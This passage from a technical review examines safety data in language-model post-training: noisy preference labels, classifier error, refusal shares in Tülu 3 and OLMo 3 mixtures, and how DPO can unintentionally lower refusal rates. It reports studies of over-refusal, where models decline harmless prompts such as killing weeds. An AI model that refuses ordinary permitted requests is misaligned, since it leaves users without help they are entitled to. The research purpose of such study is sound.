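Reward models make mistakes, and some of the pairs are close to ties, so the check doesn't show that 20–30% of the pairs have the wrong label. In UltraFeedback, both responses sometimes have the same grade, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. The version of HelpSteer2 that Djuhera and colleagues used has no ready-made pairs, so they made pairs by averaging the human ratings, which presumably lets a response gain points for verbosity. The check also isn't fully independent, since UltraFeedback was part of FsfairX's training data.

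The reward model's own errors could explain some of the disagreement between its scores and the labels. If it identifies the better response 85% of the time, and its errors are independent of the errors in the labels, its scores will match the labels in a fraction $0.85q + 0.15(1-q)$ of the pairs, where $q$ is the fraction of labels that are correct. Agreement of 70–80% then implies that 79–93% of the labels are correct. Most of these pairs are about facts, mathematics, code or writing, where a wrong label seldom ranks a harmful response above a safe one.

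Djuhera and colleagues then used their labels to build UltraMix. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that scored higher than the rejected one, dropped pairs whose chosen response scored low, and added some pairs back to balance the mix of tasks. About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO. Although UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, a Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for the same model trained on TuluDPO.

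They ignored the safety labels in this selection because, they wrote, safety does not correlate significantly with performance after training. But the 14 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, common sense, mathematics, programming and the ability to follow instructions, not harmfulness. The closest to a harmfulness test is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The lack of correlation with these scores is therefore not evidence that safety examples have no effect on harmful or biased output.

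Selecting for quality may even reduce the number of negative examples of harm. A filter for clear and specific prompts could remove the crude one-line provocations typical of HH-RLHF. According to Djuhera and colleagues, AIR, another 2025 recipe for preference data, selects pairs with moderate reward margins and high absolute scores. Flagrantly harmful responses would presumably seldom meet these criteria. Such filtering can be sensible for a dataset meant to improve mathematics or writing, but a developer who uses that dataset as the only preference data will need safety examples from another source.

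OLMo 2, Ai2's family of fully open models, has its own preference mixture. Djuhera and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 models on the five datasets but did not label that mixture, so the table contains almost no information about it. The mixture is known to contain some reversed pairs, which a single safety percentage for the whole dataset would not reveal.

### How classifier error distorts the counts

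Hardly anyone can read hundreds of thousands of pairs, so most counts of harmful text come from a classifier, and classifiers make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves alone. If $f$ is the share of all responses that it flags and $p$ is the share that are really harmful, then

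$$f = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}),$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 4% of a dataset as harmful. The true share of harmful responses is then $(0.04 + 0.97 - 1)/(0.85 + 0.97 - 1) = 0.01/0.82$, or about 1.2%. In a set of 1,000 responses, about 12 would be harmful, and the classifier would flag 10 of them. It would also flag 30 of the 988 harmless ones. Three out of four flagged responses would therefore be harmless, even though the classifier labels nearly 97% of all responses correctly.

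The result depends heavily on specificity. At 98% instead of 97%, the estimated true share doubles to 2.4%. At 96% it falls to zero, since false alarms alone would account for every flag. Sensitivity matters much less, and lowering it from 85% to 70% raises the estimate only from 1.2% to 1.5%. A modest rate of false alarms could therefore account for most of the 2–5% of entries that Djuhera and colleagues' labeller did not rate safe. Without measured error rates for the labeller, its percentages can support the conclusion that unsafe entries are uncommon, but not that a dataset with 4% has more of them than one with 2%.

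When most responses are harmful, correcting for classifier error raises the estimated harmful share instead of lowering it. GPT-4o-mini flagged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. If the same error rates applied, the true share would be about 97%, because the classifier would have missed many harmful responses. But those rates can't apply here, because a classifier with 85% sensitivity would flag at most 85% of any dataset, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.9% of the rejected responses. Either it misses almost nothing or it also flags many harmless responses. Comparing its verdicts with PKU-SafeRLHF's own safety labels would help determine which.

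Counting pairs is harder than counting single responses because the classifier has to label both responses in a pair correctly. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 have a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and 99,000 have two safe responses. If the classifier from the example errs on each response independently, it would correctly identify about 825 of the 1,000. It would also wrongly flag only the rejected response in about 2,880 of the other pairs, so fewer than one in four of the apparent negative examples would be real.

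The same classifier would wrongly flag only the chosen response in about 2,880 other pairs, making them look reversed even though the dataset contains no reversed pairs. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent because both responses answer the same prompt. A word like "kill" in a question about computer processes might trigger a false alarm for both, and the pair would then wrongly count as having two unsafe responses.

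Chehbouni and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to extend their audit to the whole harmlessness part. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 90% of their own labels and tested it on the other 10%. It correctly classified 81% of the harmful responses and 79% of the unhelpful ones, but only 52% of the acceptable ones, so a developer who used it to pick out good refusals would miss nearly half of them. The overall shares it produced were close to those from the manual reading, but the team considered the manual labels more reliable.

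## What do instruction datasets contain, and how many safety examples do they need?

Developers usually train a model on an instruction dataset before any preference data. The format of an instruction dataset has no place for a rejected response, so a safety example is a harmful request followed by a good answer, usually a refusal. A harmful answer appears only by mistake, and the model is then trained to copy it.

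As with the refused roast in Llama 2's data, training on refusals lowers the probability of harmful answers only indirectly. Suppose a model asked to plan a burglary refuses with probability 0.2, leaving 0.8 for all other replies. If SFT raises the probability of refusing to 0.9, the other replies have a total probability of 0.1. The dataset doesn't determine how that 0.1 is divided, so the burglary plan could still account for much of it. A preference pair with the plan as the rejected response would target the plan directly. How much that precision matters depends on how much good demonstrations reduce harmful answers without it.

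### From Alpaca to OLMo 3

Fine-tuning on a dataset with no added safety examples can produce a model that gives unsafe answers. Alpaca, a Stanford dataset from 2023, is one such dataset. Its instructions and answers cover general tasks and were generated by one of OpenAI's models. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and gave it malicious instructions. Of the 50 answers they read, 44 were unsafe. They complained that instruction datasets had too little safety data, by which they meant good demonstrations, whereas Qiao and colleagues wanted more bad responses marked as bad.

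OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, seems to contain some refusals. Guanaco, a model trained on part of it, gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50. It often warned that something might be illegal and then explained how to do it. Some of its advantage over the Alpaca model may come from its system prompt, which describes a polite assistant. Bianchi and colleagues also mentioned Dolly, an instruction dataset from Databricks, but did not count its safety examples.

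They found a different problem in MPT-7b-chat, which was fine-tuned partly on HH-RLHF. The model often answered malicious instructions with "I'm not sure what you're asking", a common kind of reply in HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues later read chosen harmlessness responses from the dataset and classed more than 40% of them as failures of this sort. A model that copies these responses avoids some harm, but it doesn't learn to refuse properly.

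More recent mixtures include safety examples on purpose. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), both from Ai2, list how many prompts come from each source. The table compares Tülu 3's SFT data with the data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Source of prompts | Tülu 3 | OLMo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,227 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 38,315 |
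| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 41,100 |
| **These three safety sets together** | **110,983 (11.8%)** | **89,642 (4.0%)** |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 83,054 |
| OpenAssistant | 7,132 | 6,800 |
| **Whole mixture** | **939,344** | **2,268,468** |

The safety share fell by two thirds between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 Think, but the number of safety prompts fell by only a fifth. Mathematics, science and coding make up more than 70% of the OLMo 3 Think mixture, which leaves a smaller share for everything else. OLMo 2, which came between the two models, used a mixture derived from Tülu 3's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's mixture had 939,104 prompts.

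These totals overstate the number of refusals of harmful requests, because the safety sets include harmless prompts that the model should answer. CoCoNot also covers requests that a model should turn down for reasons unrelated to harm, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat the model as a human.

The quality of the answers depends on their source. For Tülu 3, the team had GPT-4o write new answers where the originals came from a weaker model, as in WildGuardMix. For OLMo 3 Think, DeepSeek R1 answered the same kinds of safety prompt. The team then filtered out examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, repetition and other faults, and tested the code. None of the listed filters checks whether the answer to a dangerous request is safe, so if DeepSeek R1 complied with such a request, its answer could have stayed in the data as a demonstration.

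There is some evidence of this kind of error in Dolci, OLMo 3's post-training data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports several samples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. However, it also reports that safety got worse during DPO, so the samples that caused the decline may be preference pairs rather than demonstrations.

### Real conversations as demonstrations

Logs of real chats are harder to control because users ask for all sorts of things, and a model trained on the raw logs learns to copy whatever the chatbot replied. It learns to write a racist joke if a user persuaded the chatbot to write one, and to refuse if the chatbot refused. Vicuna, an early open model trained on chats that users had shared from ChatGPT, picked up some of ChatGPT's caution this way and refused to explain how to kill someone.

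WildChat, a large collection of real users' conversations, now supplies much of the general chat in open mixtures. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the Instruct version of OLMo 3, which answers without a long reasoning trace, uses 2.1 million SFT examples, of which 302,406 (about 14%) come from WildChat.

For Tülu 3, the team took only the conversations with GPT-4 and generally kept GPT-4's answers. They removed empty responses and responses that mentioned AI models or their developers. They also removed 5.4% of the conversations because the prompts overlapped with their safety tests, which would have inflated the test results. They don't describe a filter for harmful answers. Their filter on mentions of developers may have removed some good refusals, since chatbots often mention the company that built them when they decline a request.

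The team also trained a version of the model without WildChat. Its average score on six safety tests, where higher is safer, rose from 93.1 to 95.2, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The WildChat logs made the model noticeably better at general chat and seem to have made it at most slightly less safe, since a two-point difference in a single comparison could be chance.

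The training data for OLMo 3 Think reuses prompts from WildChat but replaces the answers with new ones written by DeepSeek R1. The team sorted the prompts by topic and reduced the number of irrelevant ones, such as requests for images. Replacing the answers removes anything harmful the original chatbot said, but the safety of the new answers depends on how safe DeepSeek R1 is.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a log of a million conversations with 25 chatbots. It includes automatic moderation tags, and the flagged conversations remain in it. Neither Tülu 3 nor OLMo 3 Think lists it as a source. A developer who trains on it has to decide how to use the tags, because SFT otherwise trains the model on flagged answers in the same way as the rest.

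### A few hundred refusals

To find out how many safety examples a model needs, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, mostly refusals, and turned the questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to the same 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained a separate model on each mixture. The results were similar for all three base models they used, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

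The tests included 100 malicious instructions, 178 requests for hateful arguments, 40 prompts on controversial subjects such as immigration, and 100 requests to justify physically dangerous acts. A model trained on human ratings scored the harmfulness of most responses from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's moderation tool provided a second measurement.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the training data), and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%) were enough to reduce it substantially. Adding safety examples didn't reduce general ability. On part of AlpacaEval, the model trained without safety examples beat a reference model 30.2% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the model trained with 500 and 33.0% for the model trained with 2,000. These differences are within the margin of error.

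*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) credits Bianchi and colleagues with showing that about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Their own abstract states only that adding 3% "can substantially improve" safety.

The form of the examples mattered as well as the number. When the team trained on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the models complied with malicious instructions more often. A mixture of half questions and half instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. So a model trained on plenty of refusals can still comply with harmful requests if those refusals all answer one kind of request.

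The team also found that even the model trained without safety data usually gave a safe answer when they asked for its opinion, for example on whether migrants cause violence against women. When they told it to write a reason why migrants cause this violence, it wrote one. The model could already give safe answers, and the refusals taught it to do so when given an instruction. This may be why a few hundred refusals were enough.

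### Scaling up in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment at Meta. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. They describe it as a study of the RLHF stage, but they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 for each model, using two epochs (passes through the data) and the same kind of data mix as in SFT. A comparison with the Alpaca experiment is therefore reasonable.

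Meta's safety reward model gave higher average scores as the safety data increased, and the very unsafe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant. The team suspected this was because they already had so much helpfulness data.

One of their sample prompts shows where adding more safety examples brings little further improvement. In it, a user taking part in a comedy roast asks for some "hilariously spicy" insults. The scores are from Meta's two reward models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

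| Share of the safety pool used | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 |

With 1% of the pool, the model joked about the weight of someone's mother. With 25%, it declined to be offensive but offered gentle jokes about old age and coupons. With 50% or more, it offered no jokes, which made the response less useful and only slightly safer.

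A quarter of Meta's pool is about 25,000 examples, far more than the 500 to 1,000 that Bianchi and colleagues needed. But it is only about 2.7% of the training data, which is within the 2.4% to 4.8% that worked in their Alpaca experiment. The proportion of refusals might therefore matter more than the number, although a single prompt about a comedy roast can't establish that, and the two teams used different models and measures of harm. OLMo 3 Think's 4.0% is also within the Alpaca range and Tülu 3's 11.8% is well above it, but neither figure counts only refusals.

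### Too many refusals

The roast is a mild case of over-refusal, since a reasonable person might want a chatbot to avoid insults. Refusing a plainly harmless request is harder to defend. Bianchi and colleagues tested for this with 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I shoot a photo?") or apply a violent verb to a harmless target, as in killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of these questions as if they were dangerous. Over-refusal increased with the number of safety examples, so the last thousand or so added little safety and made the model considerably less useful.

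Tests that use only ordinary prompts can miss this problem. Even with all of its safety data, Meta's model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test. It wrongly refused a far larger share of 210 borderline prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The refusal rate on both sets rose with the amount of safety data.

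Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models over-refused because the training data had too few harmless prompts that looked harmful. If every training prompt containing the word "kill" is followed by a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing whenever the word appears. That shortcut stops working if the data also includes questions about killing weeds or killing a computer process, each with a helpful answer. The model then has to use the rest of the sentence to predict the right response.

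WildJailbreak and CoCoNot both contain such look-alikes. WildJailbreak has plain requests and adversarial ones, which disguise the request with a story or some other trick, and both kinds come in harmful and harmless versions. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports a test with a 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model. The team removed refusals from the general training data so the model had to learn to refuse from WildJailbreak. After training, the model complied with 1.7% of the harmful adversarial prompts and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones, so it had learned to tell the two apart instead of refusing more of both. However, the test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts, so the model might do worse against tricks it had never seen.

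The Tülu 3 team also found that contrasting prompts such as CoCoNot's helped prevent over-refusal, but they give no separate figure for the effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also proposes more training on contrasts to reduce over-refusal.

These examples contrast two prompts, each with a good response, while a preference pair contrasts two responses to the same prompt. Both kinds of contrast can teach a model where the boundary lies, but the first needs no negative examples, so an instruction dataset can supply it.

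The wording of the refusals may matter too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe two ways of building safety data for a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned, but refusals the model wrote itself, when a system prompt told it to refuse, did not. The team believes this happened because the human refusals were very improbable under the model, so training had to change it more to make them likely. They give no figures for the comparison. They also used the refusals as chosen responses in DPO, so the result may not carry over to SFT.

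Meta did something similar with a method called context distillation. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a dangerous prompt, collected the model's safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Using this on ordinary prompts led to more false refusals, so they limited it to adversarial prompts and kept a new answer only if their safety reward model scored it above the old one.

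### Safety before any rejected response

By 2026, general instruction data contained so many refusals that researchers had to remove them before testing new safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in several languages, filtered OLMo 3's instruction data to remove everything from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal. Otherwise, the researchers could not have told which refusals the model had learned from their own examples.

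The Tülu 3 team measured what the safety sets contribute by leaving them out. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score after SFT fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and most of its other scores hardly changed. The lower score was still well above those of two other models fine-tuned from the same family of base models, which scored 43.5 and 47.8, so the rest of the mixture must have taught the model some caution, or the base model already had it. The comparison between the two versions of Tülu 3 is the cleanest recent evidence in favour of demonstrations, since both had the same kind of training and neither had yet been trained on preference pairs.

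Results from the released versions of OLMo 3 are consistent with this. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, two sets of unsafe requests, to compare the 7-billion-parameter models from each stage of training. The figures are percentages of responses that were unsafe.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
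| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and it used no rejected responses. The comparison isn't a controlled test of refusals, because SFT also taught the models to follow instructions, hold a conversation and much else.

The next stage, DPO, introduced rejected responses and made both OLMo 3 models somewhat less safe on these tests. Tülu 3's safety score also dropped after DPO, from 93.1 to 87.2 for the smaller model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70-billion-parameter one, even though its preference data included tens of thousands of safety prompts. OLMo 3 Think is a partial exception, because its 7-billion-parameter version improved slightly after DPO on Ai2's own safety average, from 65.8 to 67.7.

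These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are harmful because their data lacks negative examples. The Alpaca model was dangerous when it had seen neither refusals nor negative examples, and a few hundred refusals made it much safer. If a lack of negative examples were enough to cause the harm, adding refusals should not have worked. The results also don't show that negative examples cause harm. The rejected response in a pair may only be less helpful than the chosen one, and most pairs in these mixtures have nothing to do with safety.

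Negative examples might still help with the problems that remain. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected that experts would be able to jailbreak their models (trick them into ignoring their training). Most of these tests also measure compliance with openly harmful requests, so they would not detect a model that is polite to everyone but gives worse advice to some groups than others. No experiment here adds harmful responses marked as wrong to a fixed set of good refusals, which would be necessary to measure the extra value of negative examples.

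Meta's developers collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations before switching to comparisons for RLHF. By then, the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the ones annotators wrote, so it had little left to learn from copying them. The developers wanted more nuanced responses, and they thought RLHF might also make the model harder to jailbreak.

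## How does training use a rejected response?

Most of the safety gains in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 came from SFT. Several of these models then became less safe during DPO, the first stage to use rejected responses. A rejected response should teach a model what to avoid, but lowering its probability raises the probability of other responses, and the training data doesn't always determine which ones.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

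Training lowers the loss by changing a model's parameters in small steps against the gradient, which is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the parameters. For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(h)$, where $h$ is $\beta$ times the chosen response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus $\beta$ times the rejected response's log-ratio.

By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of two derivatives. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(h)$ with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(-h)$. The derivative of $h$ with respect to the parameters involves only the model in training, since the reference model is frozen and its probabilities are constants. Multiplying the two gives

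$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-h)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right].$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-h)$ scales both pushes and equals the probability that the model, read as a reward model, assigns to the wrong ranking. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when $h$ is 2, and rises to 0.88 when $h$ is −2, so the pairs ranked wrongly change the model the most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

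### When both responses become less likely

The push to make the chosen response more likely and the push to make the rejected one less likely act on the same parameters, so the second can also lower the chosen response's probability. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a refusal starts with a log-probability of −20, and the harmful answer paired with it starts at −22. After some training, the refusal is at −24 and the harmful answer at −40. Their log-ratios are −4 and −18, so $h$ is 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. The loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the refusal is now about 55 times less likely than it was.

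The loss would also be 0.22 if the refusal stayed at −20 while the harmful answer fell to −36, or if the refusal rose to −6 while the harmful answer stayed at −22. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that it behaved at first like a method that raises the probability of the chosen response, then for the rest of training like one that lowers the probability of both responses.

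The two responses in this example started with only about two billionths of the model's probability between them, because any particular long text is very improbable. Losing that much would hardly matter if nothing else changed. But Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked responses similar to the chosen or rejected ones, and none became more likely during DPO. If every familiar way of refusing becomes less likely, the model may start giving answers that aren't refusals.

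### Likelihood displacement

Training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as a reworded refusal, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the responses or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by using DPO to train a model on one statement and a single pair of one-token answers about whether it agreed. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers, with a different statement each time. When they trained OLMo 1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average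 from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to favour "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Displacement also happened when they left out the SFT stage.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and it also has a list for every token. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. When the chosen and rejected responses are each one token long, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

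A made-up example with two numbers per token shows how this can go wrong. The first number represents agreement and the second emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. The loss measures only the gap between "No" and "Never", which has widened, but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

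### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried the same thing with real safety training. They had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. They always labeled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

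Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in this data rewarded helpfulness, so the drops don't appear to come from the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that is common in safety training.

The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. As with preferring "No" over "Never", the rejected response in such a pair is safe, so the pair isn't a negative example of harm. Refusal rates dropped when the team trained only on these pairs, and also when it trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

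Meta's safety data has many pairs of two safe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF has many pairs of two unsafe ones. The result may not apply directly to these datasets, since Meta used its pairs to train reward models, and in this experiment each model trained on its own responses. Displacement might also have contributed to the safety losses of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 during DPO, but those losses have other possible causes, such as chosen responses that comply with unsafe requests.

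To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes while reading the chosen response, one for each token, and let $S_r$ be the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2,$$

where $\langle S_c, S_r \rangle$ is the inner product (multiply entry by entry, then add) and $\lVert S_c \rVert^2$ is the inner product of $S_c$ with itself. The score is zero for two identical responses, and far below zero if the responses have little in common inside the model. It tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, so for filtering the team used a version that corrects for length.

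They checked the score on UltraFeedback by training on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the sets with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement, so two responses can share few words and still be too similar for DPO.

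In two small models that already refused most of the prompts, DPO lowered refusal rates when trained on all the refusal pairs but raised them when the team kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Low scores were more common among pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, so the filter had largely picked out the safe-over-unsafe pairs. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully.

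### The squeezing effect

In Ren and Sutherland's account, the result depends instead on how likely the rejected response was to begin with. Suppose a model has four possible outputs with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. A gradient step that penalizes one output lowers its score and raises the score of each other output in proportion to that other output's current probability. The table shows the result of one large step.

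| Output | Before | After penalizing D | After penalizing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalizing D, which was already rare, takes less than a percentage point of probability from D and more than eight from B and C, which were not penalized. All of the lost probability goes to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Penalizing A, however, spreads its probability over the alternatives.

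Public preference datasets mostly contain responses written by other models or by people, which the model in training would seldom write itself. Penalizing such a response strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. That is helpful if it tends to refuse the licence-plate request and harmful if it tends to answer it in different words. Pairs sampled from the model itself avoid some of this problem, and Ren and Sutherland think this partly explains why they often work better. (Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs came from the models themselves, so sampling this way doesn't prevent displacement.)

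The factor $\sigma(-h)$ should limit the damage by shrinking the push once the model ranks a pair correctly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, reports that the factor often doesn't shrink the push enough when the rejected response is an "easy negative". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small model trained on HH-RLHF. Both responses in a pair lost probability, and responses that were already unlikely lost disproportionately more.

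*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a follow-up to Ren and Sutherland's work, reports a counterintuitive remedy, raising the probability of the rejected response before DPO begins. Doing this with SFT on safety data would mean first training the model to imitate harmful answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews another explanation for the falling probabilities, which is that the fall is inevitable if the chosen responses are typical of what the reference model writes. Any change to the model would then lower their average log-probability, because the reference model gives its own samples the highest average log-probability of any distribution. But chosen responses won a comparison or came from another model, so they need not be typical. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)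 points to interference, in which an update on one pair changes the probability of related responses in other pairs. Interference may make displacement worse, but it can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single pair.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that the squeezing account describes one isolated penalty, whereas DPO applies thousands of penalties while also pushing the model towards chosen responses. They took the answers that a fully trained model gave to new prompts and measured, at earlier stages of training, whether each half of the DPO gradient moved the model towards or away from those answers. On prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the chosen responses. On prompts from a different dataset, the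 chosen half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, and the rejected half did so later.

Removing the rejected half early in training lowered the model's win rate, even though that half was moving the model away from its final answers at the time. Rejected responses therefore seem to restrain the model in a useful way at that stage, not just damage it. The win rates measure general quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of refusals.

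### Penalties without a chosen response

Some methods need only the harmful answer. The simplest is gradient ascent, which lowers the answer's log-probability by using it as the loss. This loss has no lower bound. The downward push is as strong at a log-probability of −400 as at −22, and training for too long ruins the model's other abilities.

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, uses $-\log(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the probability of an unwanted token. This loss can't go below zero, and it shrinks as the token becomes less likely, from 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 to 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes the method as a remedy for repetitive text. It usually penalizes tokens that have already appeared, while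 ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. NEAT likewise combines the penalty on its worst response with an imitation loss. Harmful answers are harder to penalize this way because most of their tokens are ordinary words that the model has to use elsewhere.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gets a bounded penalty by leaving the chosen response out of the DPO loss:

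$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight is 0.28 once the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen from −22 to −40. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

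Researchers developed NPO for unlearning, the removal of private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a trained model. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not require anyone to specify what the model should answer instead. This is convenient for unlearning, but it is a serious gap for a chatbot because, although the bound limits how far the model moves, nothing in the data directs it towards a refusal.

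### Fixing the direction of each response

KTO fills part of that gap without needing pairs. It rewards desirable responses as well as penalizing undesirable ones. A desirable response contributes the loss $\lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))]$, which falls as its log-ratio $r$ rises above the baseline $z_0$. For an undesirable response, $r$ and $z_0$ swap places and the weight is $\lambda_U$.

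KTO counts each response separately, so a dataset can contain far more accepted responses than rejected ones, or the reverse. *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as robust to this imbalance. A response's effect on training is strongest near the baseline and fades on both sides of it, so a label that the rest of the data contradicts can have less influence. However, the developer needs absolute labels, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the right label depends on how good the model already is.

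Their own method, anchored preference optimization (APO), uses pairs but lets the developer decide which way each response should move. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ as the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, each multiplied by $\beta$, its two versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

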